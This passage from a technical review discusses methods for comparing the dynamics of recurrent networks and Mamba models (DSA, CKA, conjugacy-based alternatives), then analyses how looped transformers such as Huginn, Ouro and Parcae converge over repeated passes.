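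One would expect this if the reference networks were building their update rule from the component rules. But the pretrained networks were also learning the combined task, and any two networks that learn the same task might become more alike. Pretraining another group on three unrelated tasks would show whether the components matter.

Guilhot and colleagues may have found no gradual effect because they recorded hidden states only while the two signals were present, before the delay began. Their data therefore mostly excluded the dynamics that hold a decision in memory during the delay. The delay embedding also joined 33 states taken six steps apart. This span covers nearly all of the 200 steps analysed, so each trial supplied only a few joined states.

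The measures of shape, CKA and Procrustes distance, did not detect the differences in the table, but they detected some effect of training history in another analysis. Across all pairs of finished networks, the share of training tasks that two networks had in common explained 52 percent of the variation in DSA, 40 percent in Procrustes distance and 30 percent in CKA.

Guilhot and colleagues also tested whether networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy. They did when similarity was measured with DSA, but the relationship explained only about 12 percent of the variation. With the other two measures, the relationship was very weak, and more similar networks had less similar accuracy. The DSA result could largely reflect differences between groups, since untrained networks have both unusual dynamics and poor accuracy. Repeating the regression within each group would test this.

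### Mamba and the problem of inputs

Guilhot and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mamba models, which also carry a state from step to step. These models learned the combined task 2.7 times faster than the recurrent networks, and their DSA distances followed a different order. Untrained models were about as close to the reference as fully pretrained ones (p = 0.75), and partly pretrained models were closer than fully pretrained ones. Only the models restricted to training their input weights differed clearly from the rest, and they were the farthest from the reference.

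The researchers suggest that Mamba's state dynamics are rich enough for such simple tasks before training, and that training therefore mostly adjusts how later layers read the state. Networks designed this way, with fixed recurrent weights and a trained output, are called *reservoir networks*.

CKA and Procrustes distance both separated untrained from fully pretrained Mamba models very clearly, which complicates this explanation because it shows that training did change the states. Either the update rule stayed the same while the states took on a new shape, or DSA failed to detect a change in the rule. A more direct test of the reservoir explanation would be to freeze Mamba's recurrent part at its random starting weights and train only the later layers. If the models still learned the task as quickly, the explanation would be much stronger.

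Inputs may also explain why one group stood out. As *InputDSA* points out, DSA ignores inputs, so it can classify two similar systems as different if something drives them differently. Networks that train only their input weights change exactly this. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) describes a remedy, which fits the model

$$V(t+\delta t)=A\,V(t)+B\,s(t),$$

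with separate matrices for the hidden state $V$ and the input $s$. The distance between two systems then splits into one part for the recurrent rule and another for how inputs enter the state. Applied to the combined-task networks, this could show whether the frozen groups differed in their recurrent dynamics or only in their inputs.

We can infer little about weights even from a correct match between dynamics. *Pixels over Symbols* warns that different weights can produce similar dynamics, and that similar weights can produce different dynamics when the inputs differ.

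### When two systems are the same up to relabelling

Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being *topologically conjugate*. Two systems with updates $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if there is a one-to-one relabelling $h$ of their states, continuous in both directions, such that

$$h(f(x))=g(h(x))\quad\text{for every state }x.$$

Two systems are conjugate if updating the first and then relabelling its states gives the same result as relabelling first and then updating the second. Rotations by 30 and 60 degrees are not conjugate, because no relabelling can turn a 12-step cycle into a 6-step one.

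*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that DSA cannot establish conjugacy. A relabelling $h$ from the first system's states to the second's also determines how every measurement changes, because a measurement $v$ of the second system becomes the measurement $v(h(x))$ of the first. If $P$ is the matrix that describes this change, and $F$ and $G$ are the Koopman matrices of the two systems, conjugacy implies $PF=GP$ for this particular $P$. DSA instead accepts any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that makes $F$ and $G$ agree.

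Some of these matrices do not correspond to any relabelling of the states. For example, one matrix swaps two measurements on the interval from −1 to 1, the constant 1 and the position $x$, each scaled to the same size. This swap is an orthogonal change of coordinates, but no relabelling can turn the constant into $x$, because a constant measurement has the same value in every state however the states are labelled.

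Different systems can therefore pass the test. For example, one system consists of all sequences of heads and tails that are endless in both directions, with an update that shifts every symbol one place. A second system is the same but uses three symbols. An orthogonal change of coordinates, in infinitely many dimensions, makes their Koopman operators identical. But the first shift leaves two sequences unchanged (all heads and all tails), while the second leaves three. A relabelling would have to preserve that number, so the systems are not conjugate. A DSA distance of zero is thus not sufficient for conjugacy, even with perfect data. The example does not show how often trained networks would cause this error.

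Two systems can also be conjugate without having zero distance, because $P$ is orthogonal only for special relabellings, such as those that preserve volume. Suppose we stretch the circle of the 30-degree rotation into an ellipse three times as wide as it is high. The state still takes 12 steps to go around, so the stretched system is conjugate to the original. Yet the orthogonally aligned distance between their update matrices is 1.05, more than the 0.73 between the two rotations that really differ. DSA as Ostrow and colleagues define it avoids this mistake because it rescales to equal variance, which turns the ellipse back into a circle, but rescaling cannot generally undo a curved distortion.

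Godara and colleagues tested such distortions on the logistic map, $f_k(x)=kx(1-x)$, which settles at a fixed point when $k=2$ and is chaotic when $k=4$. They took ten values of $k$ in this range and made a conjugate twin of each map with the relabelling $h_\theta(x)=x+\theta\sin(\pi x)$. They computed the distances between all pairs of original maps, then the distances between the original maps and the twins. A measure that is invariant under conjugacy should give the same pattern both times. For DSA, the correlation between the two sets of distances dropped below 0.5 before $\theta$ reached 0.3.

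In another experiment, the researchers kept the maps the same but described one side with sine and cosine functions and the other with polynomials. The correlation for DSA was 0.67, although the dynamics had not changed.

Both experiments used hand-picked measurements instead of delays. A third experiment used delay embedding on a simple system that shrinks towards a point, and DSA again gave large distances between conjugate versions. However, Godara and colleagues describe projecting the delay vectors onto their leading directions without rescaling them to equal variance, so some of the error may not occur in the original method.

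### Searching for the relabelling itself

Godara and colleagues propose *conjugacy-based similarity analysis* (CSA), which considers only changes of coordinates that come from a relabelling. The researcher supplies a family of candidate relabellings $h_\theta$. For each one, a regression finds the matrix $P_\theta$ that predicts the second system's measurements at $h_\theta(x)$ from the first system's measurements at $x$. The score is the smallest remaining mismatch:

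$$d_{\text{CSA}}(F,G)=\min_\theta\frac{\lVert P_\theta F-GP_\theta\rVert_F}{\lVert P_\theta\rVert_F}.$$

On the logistic maps, the correlation stayed close to 1 as the distortion grew, and CSA recovered the true value of $\theta$. When one side used sines and the other used polynomials, the correlation was 0.98.

In every experiment, however, the true relabelling was in the family that CSA searched. Godara and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of the alignment, but nobody knows the right family for two trained networks with 256 neurons each. CSA will miss real conjugacies if the family is too small, and a very flexible family may contain a relabelling that fits the sampled states by chance. The comparison is therefore good evidence about DSA's error but weak evidence that CSA would do better on real networks.

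Ostrow and colleagues had already suggested that researchers who care only about conjugacy could instead let $C$ be any invertible matrix. This would remove errors caused by stretching, but would also allow many more matrices that no relabelling could produce.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of DSA that was about 15 times faster in the paper's tests and chooses the rank automatically. This version still searches for the best orthogonal matrix, so the same objection applies.

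They see it as a strength that their method can separate two nonlinear systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, which a method based on eigenvalues alone could barely tell apart. Whether this is a strength depends on what is being tested. If two purely linear systems have the same distinct eigenvalues, an invertible linear map always turns one into the other, so someone testing for conjugacy would consider separating them a false alarm.

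Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, search directly for a nonlinear relabelling, without a Koopman approximation or a hand-picked family. Their method, DFORM, trains a neural network to bend one system's state space until its directions of motion match the other's. On two versions of a standard oscillator whose cycles had different shapes, the average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.90 with a linear map and 0.97 with a nonlinear one.

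Chen and colleagues also identify a weakness of methods that align linear approximations. Many different coordinate changes can make two matrices agree, and most of them misplace the original systems' fixed points. DFORM sometimes found such solutions too when its samples lay mainly near one fixed point, but restarting the search five times and keeping the best result usually corrected this.

A flexible search can still fail on easy cases. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of *DFORM* on two-dimensional oscillators related by a linear map, and it reached a similarity above 0.99 for only 22 of 30 pairs. DFORM also ignores speed by default, so it would treat the two rotations from the start of this section as the same system if they were continuous motions, although DSA separates them.

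The argument over alignment matters most for separately trained networks, whose coordinates may have little in common. A network and its later checkpoint have the same neurons, so a researcher can reduce both sets of delay vectors to one shared set of directions and compare the two fitted matrices without alignment. If the matrices agree, the fitted rule has stayed the same for the sampled states. If they agree only after a rotation, the rule may be the same in new coordinates, but the objections of Godara and colleagues then apply.

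## Looped transformers: convergence over repeated passes and what it hides

A looped transformer receives no new words between passes, so every change in its state comes from the repeated block. In many looped models, the state stops changing after some number of passes. Further passes are then redundant, but we can learn very little from this convergence about how the model reached its answer.

Most looped language models have three parts. A *prelude* of ordinary layers turns the words into vectors $e$. The shared block then updates a state $x$ repeatedly, and a *coda* of ordinary layers turns the last state into a prediction. In many designs every pass also receives $e$ again, which researchers call *input injection*:

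$$x_{r+1}=F(x_r,e).$$

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, starts from a random state. Before each pass, it concatenates the current state with $e$ and uses a learned matrix to bring the result back to the original width. Extra passes add computation but no weights, and an engineer can choose the number of passes after training.

### Four models over 128 passes

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 grade-school maths problems. One of them, the retrofitted Llama, is a 1-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers converted into a looped model by further training.

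| Model | Layers in the block | Typical passes in training | Input injection | State settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

For each layer, they measured the distance between the state after pass $r$ and the state after pass 128. This distance is 0 at pass 128 for any model, so the evidence for convergence is how early it gets close to 0. A state drifting in a straight line at constant speed would still have half the distance left at pass 64. Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae got close to their final states very early, while Ouro kept drifting.

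Ouro's steps from one pass to the next did become small, but small steps don't guarantee convergence. If a state moves in one direction by $1/r$ at pass $r$, its steps are below 0.01 by the end of the run, yet it travels 0.69 between passes 64 and 128 and would never converge. A plot of step sizes alone would make this state look settled.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes Ouro's convergence as mostly complete by the third pass. This is compatible with the drift because it concerns the content researchers can decode during the four passes Ouro uses in training, while the drift concerns the position of the state over 128 passes. Even within the four passes, "mostly" may be an overstatement, because Ouro's trained gate, which gives a probability of stopping after each pass, puts on average only 51 percent of that probability on the first three.

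*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) provides a second measurement for two of the model families. It measured Huginn over 32 passes and four sizes of Parcae over 15, on 1,000 sequences of general text. In all five models, the relative change in the state and in the attention patterns shrank with each further pass. This is again a measure of step size, so it is less direct evidence of convergence than the distance to a late state.

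### A fixed point for every layer

If the whole block has reached a fixed point, each layer inside it has too, but generally a different one. Suppose the block consists of two layers, $B_1$ and then $B_2$, and one pass leaves the state $x$ unchanged, so $B_2(B_1(x))=x$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

$$B_1(B_2(y))=y,\qquad y=B_1(x).$$

The state $y$ between the layers is therefore also the same on every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers.

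In a simple example, the state is a single number, the first layer adds 2 to it, and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the state is 2 and then 1 in the first pass, 3 and 1.5 in the second, and 3.5 and 1.75 in the third. It approaches 4 after the first layer and 2 after the second. Comparing the same layer across passes eventually shows almost no change, even though the state still changes between layers within each pass. The state settles into a closed cycle, as Blayney and colleagues saw when they plotted the retrofitted Llama's states in two dimensions.

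When the state settles, attention must settle too, because the same weights compute it on every pass. The change in a layer's attention pattern is provably at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. Over eight passes, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. This held even in Ouro, although its patterns drifted at later passes.

Each cycle often resembles one run through an ordinary transformer. Blayney and colleagues measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and correlated this profile with that of a comparable model without a loop. The average correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The Llama correlation is high partly because eight of the 14 layers compared lie outside the loop and come from the original Llama. Parcae is better evidence because it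 was trained from scratch.

### What input injection does

To explain why injection helps, Blayney and colleagues split the update into a linear part and a remainder $\mathcal R$, which holds everything that attention and the feed-forward networks contribute:

$$x_{r+1}=Ax_r+Be+\mathcal R(x_r,e).$$

Without $\mathcal R$, the state converges from every starting point if the *spectral radius* of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If the state is a single number, with $A=0.5$ and $Be=1$, a state that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and one that starts at 10 goes to 6, 4 and 3. Both approach 2, which the input determines. With $A=1$, the state would grow by 1 on every pass.

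In a model without injection, the residual stream carries the old state forward, so $A$ is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. Shrinking $A$ without adding injection would make the linear part gradually erase the input. Injection adds the input again on every pass, so the old state can decay without the input being lost.

Standard weight initialisation tends to put the radius below 1. For a wide model whose injection matrix has independent random entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, the radius is about $\sigma\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the width. Xavier initialisation, a common scheme, gives about 0.82. Blayney and colleagues measured the radius after training in three retrofitted models and found 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. Huginn's value was 0.24, but the formula does not describe Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the residual stream.

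Even in Parcae and the retrofitted models, the state can diverge despite a small radius if the remainder, which also depends on the state, amplifies differences enough. Stability also depends on the details of the architecture. In tests on 12-layer models with random weights, injection produced stable fixed points with most arrangements of the normalisation steps, but not with Ouro's. Without injection, every arrangement was unstable. One of the unstable arrangements still had a cosine similarity close to 1 between passes, because the norm of its residual stream grew so large that each new addition barely changed the stream's direction.

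Blayney and colleagues also tested the effect of stability directly. They replaced $A$ with a single number $\rho$ in versions of the smallest Parcae model, trained them with at most 16 passes, and then ran them for up to 128. With $\rho=0.25$, prediction error stayed level and the attention profile kept its shape. With $\rho=1$, the state kept growing, prediction error rose once the number of passes exceeded the trained range, and the profile drifted. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Ouro with Huginn, because those two models differ in many other ways, though it comes from models with only 140 million parameters.

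Injection may also change where a looped model keeps its information. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, a concept in Ouro is lost between passes, and the next pass has to derive it again. In Huginn, a concept computed in the second or third pass stays readable through the last of the 16 passes, but the injected input sustains it more than the state does. A stable readout across passes therefore does not prove that the loop has stored anything.

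Learned gates on the updates can also stop the hidden state from changing between passes. *recAMPLIFY* (2026) ran looped protein models for 50 passes, though they were trained with only six. In two versions with these gates, the change per pass shrank almost to zero within a few passes of the sixth.

### Tokens that settle at different times

An average over tokens hides large differences between them. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a small looped model with a random number of passes, about eight on average. After each pass, he computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the previous ones, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average divergence over tokens fell from 0.39 at the second pass to 0.0005 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth.

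Under Logan's threshold of 0.001, half the tokens had settled by about the sixth pass. A tenth were still changing at the eighth pass, and one in a thousand at the sixteenth. White space settled earliest and content words latest. Logan then stopped each token once its prediction had settled, which matched the quality of eight passes with an average of 4.94. A linear classifier trained to predict from the state when a token would settle saved almost nothing. The comparison comes from one model and one random seed.

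*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in Huginn. It counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2 percent per pass. Later tokens often settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between position in the text and settling time was only 0.14. A token's state can therefore be almost constant while the states of the tokens it attends to are still changing.

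Huginn's developers had noticed that some tokens' states never settle, but circle (*orbits*) or move steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues searched the whole maths test set for such tokens. Such tokens made up 0.02 percent of Huginn's tokens, or 0.14 percent after a long prompt that gave the model a persona, and practically none of the retrofitted Llama's. In the largest orbits, the layers' attention profiles stayed much the same.

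These percentages depend on the definition. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its last state in 90 percent of the passes. A state that circled within 18 degrees of its final direction would therefore count as settled, as would one that grew in length without changing direction. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact figures change with the settings, although orbits were rare under every setting they tried.

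### How training shapes the steps

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) compared a model's states across both passes and training checkpoints. The model resembled GPT-2 and had three separate loops. Within each loop, the steps shrank over the first five to ten passes, and they shrank faster at later checkpoints. The angle between successive steps also became steadier. At later checkpoints it was about 50 to 60 degrees, so the state followed a curve instead of moving straight towards its end point.

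Pappone and colleagues end the loop when two successive steps are nearly the same, twice in a row. This saved time with little loss in prediction quality, while a rule that stops when steps become small lost quality at loose thresholds. However, a state that drifts in a straight line at constant speed also has identical steps, so their rule could stop a computation that is still under way.

A residual vector's length can keep growing over repeated passes while its direction nearly settles. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained six-block models without input injection, repeating each block separately. One model always used two passes per block in training. When Kolokolov ran it with six, its residual vectors grew by about 9 percent per pass, while the typical turn per pass shrank from about 11 degrees to about 4. The next layer rescales its input, so only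 the direction affects it, and the direction had nearly settled. Yet the loss rose from 2.92 to 4.06 in one run and to 3.43 in another.

Some of this settling follows from the growth in length, because an addition of constant size turns a longer vector less. Growth of 9 percent per pass would by itself multiply one minus the cosine by about 0.84 each time. Kolokolov measured factors of 0.6 to 0.8, so the additions must also have become smaller or better aligned with the state. He concludes that the direction was converging on a state that the output layer had never been trained to decode. A stopping rule based on step size would never have stopped this model, and one based on direction would have stopped it only after its predictions had worsened.

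Training with a varying number of passes removed most of the problem, but the range affected how much the later passes changed the state. When the number varied from one to six, the model learned to make most of its changes in the first pass, and the learned gates scaled later updates to between 0.1 and 0.5 of full strength. When it varied from two to four, the gates were mostly between 0.5 and 1, and the second pass turned the state about five times as much by the same cosine measure. Both models were stable at eight passes, but much of the first model's stability came from later passes changing the state very little.

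The number of passes that training backpropagates through also matters. Huang and colleagues trained one model with exactly five passes and backpropagated through all of them. Running it for 64 passes raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25 percent. When they backpropagated through only the last two passes, the increase was at most 2 percent.

Huang and colleagues also describe a test of whether the final state can replace the states that led to it. Attention reads vectors called keys and values from earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for every pass. If the tokens' states have settled, the last set should work for all passes. Using only the last set barely changes Huginn's accuracy on maths problems, but Ouro's accuracy collapses. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to convergence. Unlike a high similarity score, the test measures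 what the model can do with a settled state.

### Why settled passes all look alike

Once a state is fixed, every later comparison gives the same result, whatever came before. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, put this as a proposition. Let $G$ be the function that one pass applies for a given input, and suppose the state reaches a fixed point $h^*$ at pass $\tau^*$. Then, from that pass on:

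- Skipping passes leaves the output unchanged.
- The Jacobian of $G$, the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the state on the next state, is the same at every pass.
- Any features, or diagrams of how features influence one another, are the same if researchers compute them from the activations at each pass.

Since $G(h^*)=h^*$, applying $G$ to $h^*$ any number of times gives $h^*$. The Jacobian, the features and the diagrams depend only on the state, so they don't change either. This does not constrain the passes before $\tau^*$.

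The same argument applies to the standard similarity measures. Once the state stops changing between passes, any two later passes have identical activation matrices, so cosine similarity and CKA are 1 and Procrustes distance is 0. If the state is only nearly fixed, the scores are close to these values, provided that each pass shrinks small differences.

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers to see whether this matters in practice. Half learned to output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The other half learned to add 1 to a binary number. All solved every example at the lengths used in training, but on longer inputs their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one pass never made a correct answer wrong. No measure of similarity between passes had a correlation with accuracy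 on longer inputs stronger than 0.32, positive or negative.

Saturation is probably not the only reason that the average cosine similarity between neighbouring passes did not predict which models would generalise, since it ranged from 0.59 to 0.94 across the models. Similarity between passes may be a poor guide to a model's algorithm even before the state settles.

### Convergence time and the moving frontier

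Zhang and colleagues therefore measured when each part of the answer became final. For an input of length $n$ that the model solves in $T$ passes, let $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ be the answer decoded at position $i$ after pass $t$. The *convergence time* is the first pass from which that answer never changes again:

$$\tau(n,i)=\min\{k:\hat y_i^{\,t}=\hat y_i^{\,T}\ \text{for all}\ t\geq k\}.$$

The way the largest convergence time grows with input length $n$ indicates what kind of algorithm the model uses. If it stays constant, the model uses a shortcut that handles all positions at once. If it grows with the logarithm of $n$, the model probably combines neighbouring positions into pairs, then fours, then eights. If it grows in proportion to $n$, the model works through the sequence in order. As a check, one model was shown only one new input symbol per pass, which forced it to work in sequence, and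 its largest convergence time grew by exactly one pass per symbol.

The main task was the *group word problem*. In one version, each input symbol stands for one of the 24 ways of reordering four objects, and the model must give the combined effect of all the reorderings up to each position. A shortcut is theoretically possible for this version, but none of the successful models learned it. Each pass extended the solved part of the sequence by a roughly constant number of positions $v$. Zhang and colleagues call the edge of the solved part the *computation frontier*.

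Its speed depended on the number of passes that training allowed:

| Passes allowed for $n$ positions | Speed needed to finish | Median speed learned |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

Zhang and colleagues call this the *budget law*, $v\approx n_{\text{train}}/T_{\text{train}}$. Across 23 models, speed was almost exactly proportional to the needed speed (it grew as the needed speed to the power 0.98). But on the odd-or-even task, the frontier always moved at least 1 to 1.5 positions per pass, however many passes were available. On a harder group with 60 elements, it reached only about 2.5 positions per pass when the training setup required 4. The researchers have not shown that faster solutions are equally easy to learn, so it is unclear whether training is biased toward the slowest solution that finishes in time.

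Suppose a model solves 2 positions per pass and the input has 32, so it finishes after 16 passes. If the finished state is a fixed point, the last 16 passes of a 32-pass run change nothing, and 16 of the 31 comparisons between neighbouring passes have a similarity of exactly 1. A model that solved everything in the first pass by a shortcut would be equally stable over the last 16 passes, so only the first 16 can distinguish the two models.

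Real models do not always stay at the correct answer once they reach it. A group of small models trained on the 24 reorderings had a speed $v$ of about 2 positions per pass. On inputs of $n = 32$ positions, their average accuracy was 38 percent after 4 passes, 69 percent after 8 and 97 percent after 16, then fell to 85 percent after 32 and 78 percent after 48. Stopping after about $n/v$ passes avoids most of this loss, and an engineer can estimate $v$ from inputs of ordinary length.

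A decoded answer might become final some time after the model has computed it, so Zhang and colleagues also intervened. They replaced the state at one position after one pass with a state from another input, then let the remaining passes run. The damage appeared only at later positions, which an attention mask that lets tokens read only earlier ones would ensure anyway. More informatively, positions the frontier had already passed were unaffected by damage at earlier positions, while those it had not yet reached became wrong too. The boundary between the two groups moved at the speed they had measured from the decoded answers.

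The same intervention distinguishes a state that stays constant when undisturbed from one that also returns after a disturbance. When the researchers corrupted an answer behind the frontier, one model repaired it almost completely, while the other three kept the wrong value for the rest of the run. The answers behind the frontier had looked equally settled in all four models, so comparing undisturbed passes cannot detect this difference.

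Measurements from the early part of the run also predicted generalisation better. In three populations of 16 models that differed only in their random seed, the share of the input that the frontier had covered after the number of passes used in training correlated with accuracy on longer inputs at 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58. The similarity between neighbouring passes had correlations of −0.02, −0.77 and 0.01 with the same accuracy. In the second population, many models failed to learn the task at all, and high similarity was a sign that a model had stopped computing too soon.

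These models had at most 25 million parameters, and their tasks have a known correct answer at every position. Zhang and colleagues did not test Huginn or Ouro. Ordinary text has no list of intermediate answers to decode, so it is harder to tell whether a language model's early passes carry out successive steps.

### Whether late motion does useful work

Continued movement in a loop's state also does not prove that the loop is still making progress on the problem. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied a small looped model called FPRM that solves Sudoku puzzles. Near a solution, its state flips from one side of the fixed point to the other on successive passes, and the swings shrink slowly.

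Halving the flipping part of every update, starting before the answer had settled, lowered final accuracy by 5.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing the same amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate lowered it by 1.1 points (0 to 2.8). These intervals overlap, so the evidence that flipping matters more than other movement is only suggestive. When the halving started after the answer had settled, accuracy did not change. The late flips therefore did not help the answer, though earlier flips of the same form probably did.

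Useless motion can still delay convergence. Park and Rusch split the distance from the solution into the flipping part $u$ and the rest, $z$:

$$u_{r+1}=-s\,u_r,\qquad z_{r+1}=Mz_r+b\,u_r.$$

Even if $M$ alone would shrink $z$ quickly, $u$ keeps pushing $z$, so in the long run $z$ shrinks only by the factor $s$ per pass. Getting a thousand times closer to the solution takes about 135 passes with $s=0.95$ and 31 with $s=0.8$. Removing $u$ once and letting the model continue made its state settle earlier, by about the amount the equations predicted. A model that runs until its state stops moving can therefore continue for many passes after the answer is final.

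Late motion is not always so harmless. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) describes a looped network that adds numbers. Its answer was final within about five passes, but its state was still moving at the last pass, in directions that the output layer ignores. A network of the same type that computed running sums had almost identical motion statistics, but extra passes cut its accuracy from 100 to 65 percent on problems of the size it had trained on and from 56 to 4 percent on the next size up. The size and growth rate of the motion could not distinguish the two cases, but its direction relative to the output layer might have.

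Park and Rusch built a model, QRR, that treats each token's state as a list of complex numbers. Rotating all of a token's numbers by the same angle never changes the prediction, and QRR stops when nothing changes apart from such rotations. On Sudoku it stopped within the limit on 98 percent of puzzles, after a median of 27 passes, and 99.9 percent of those answers were correct. FPRM took a median of 122 passes, and 91.1 percent of its answers were correct. QRR differs from FPRM in other ways, but a version of QRR that allowed only one common angle for all tokens never met the stopping rule, although it still solved 91 percent of the puzzles.

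CKA could fail to detect this kind of convergence. It doesn't change when every row of the activation matrix is rotated in the same way, but in QRR each token can rotate by its own angle. The similarities between tokens would then change from pass to pass, lowering CKA even though everything the prediction depends on stayed the same.
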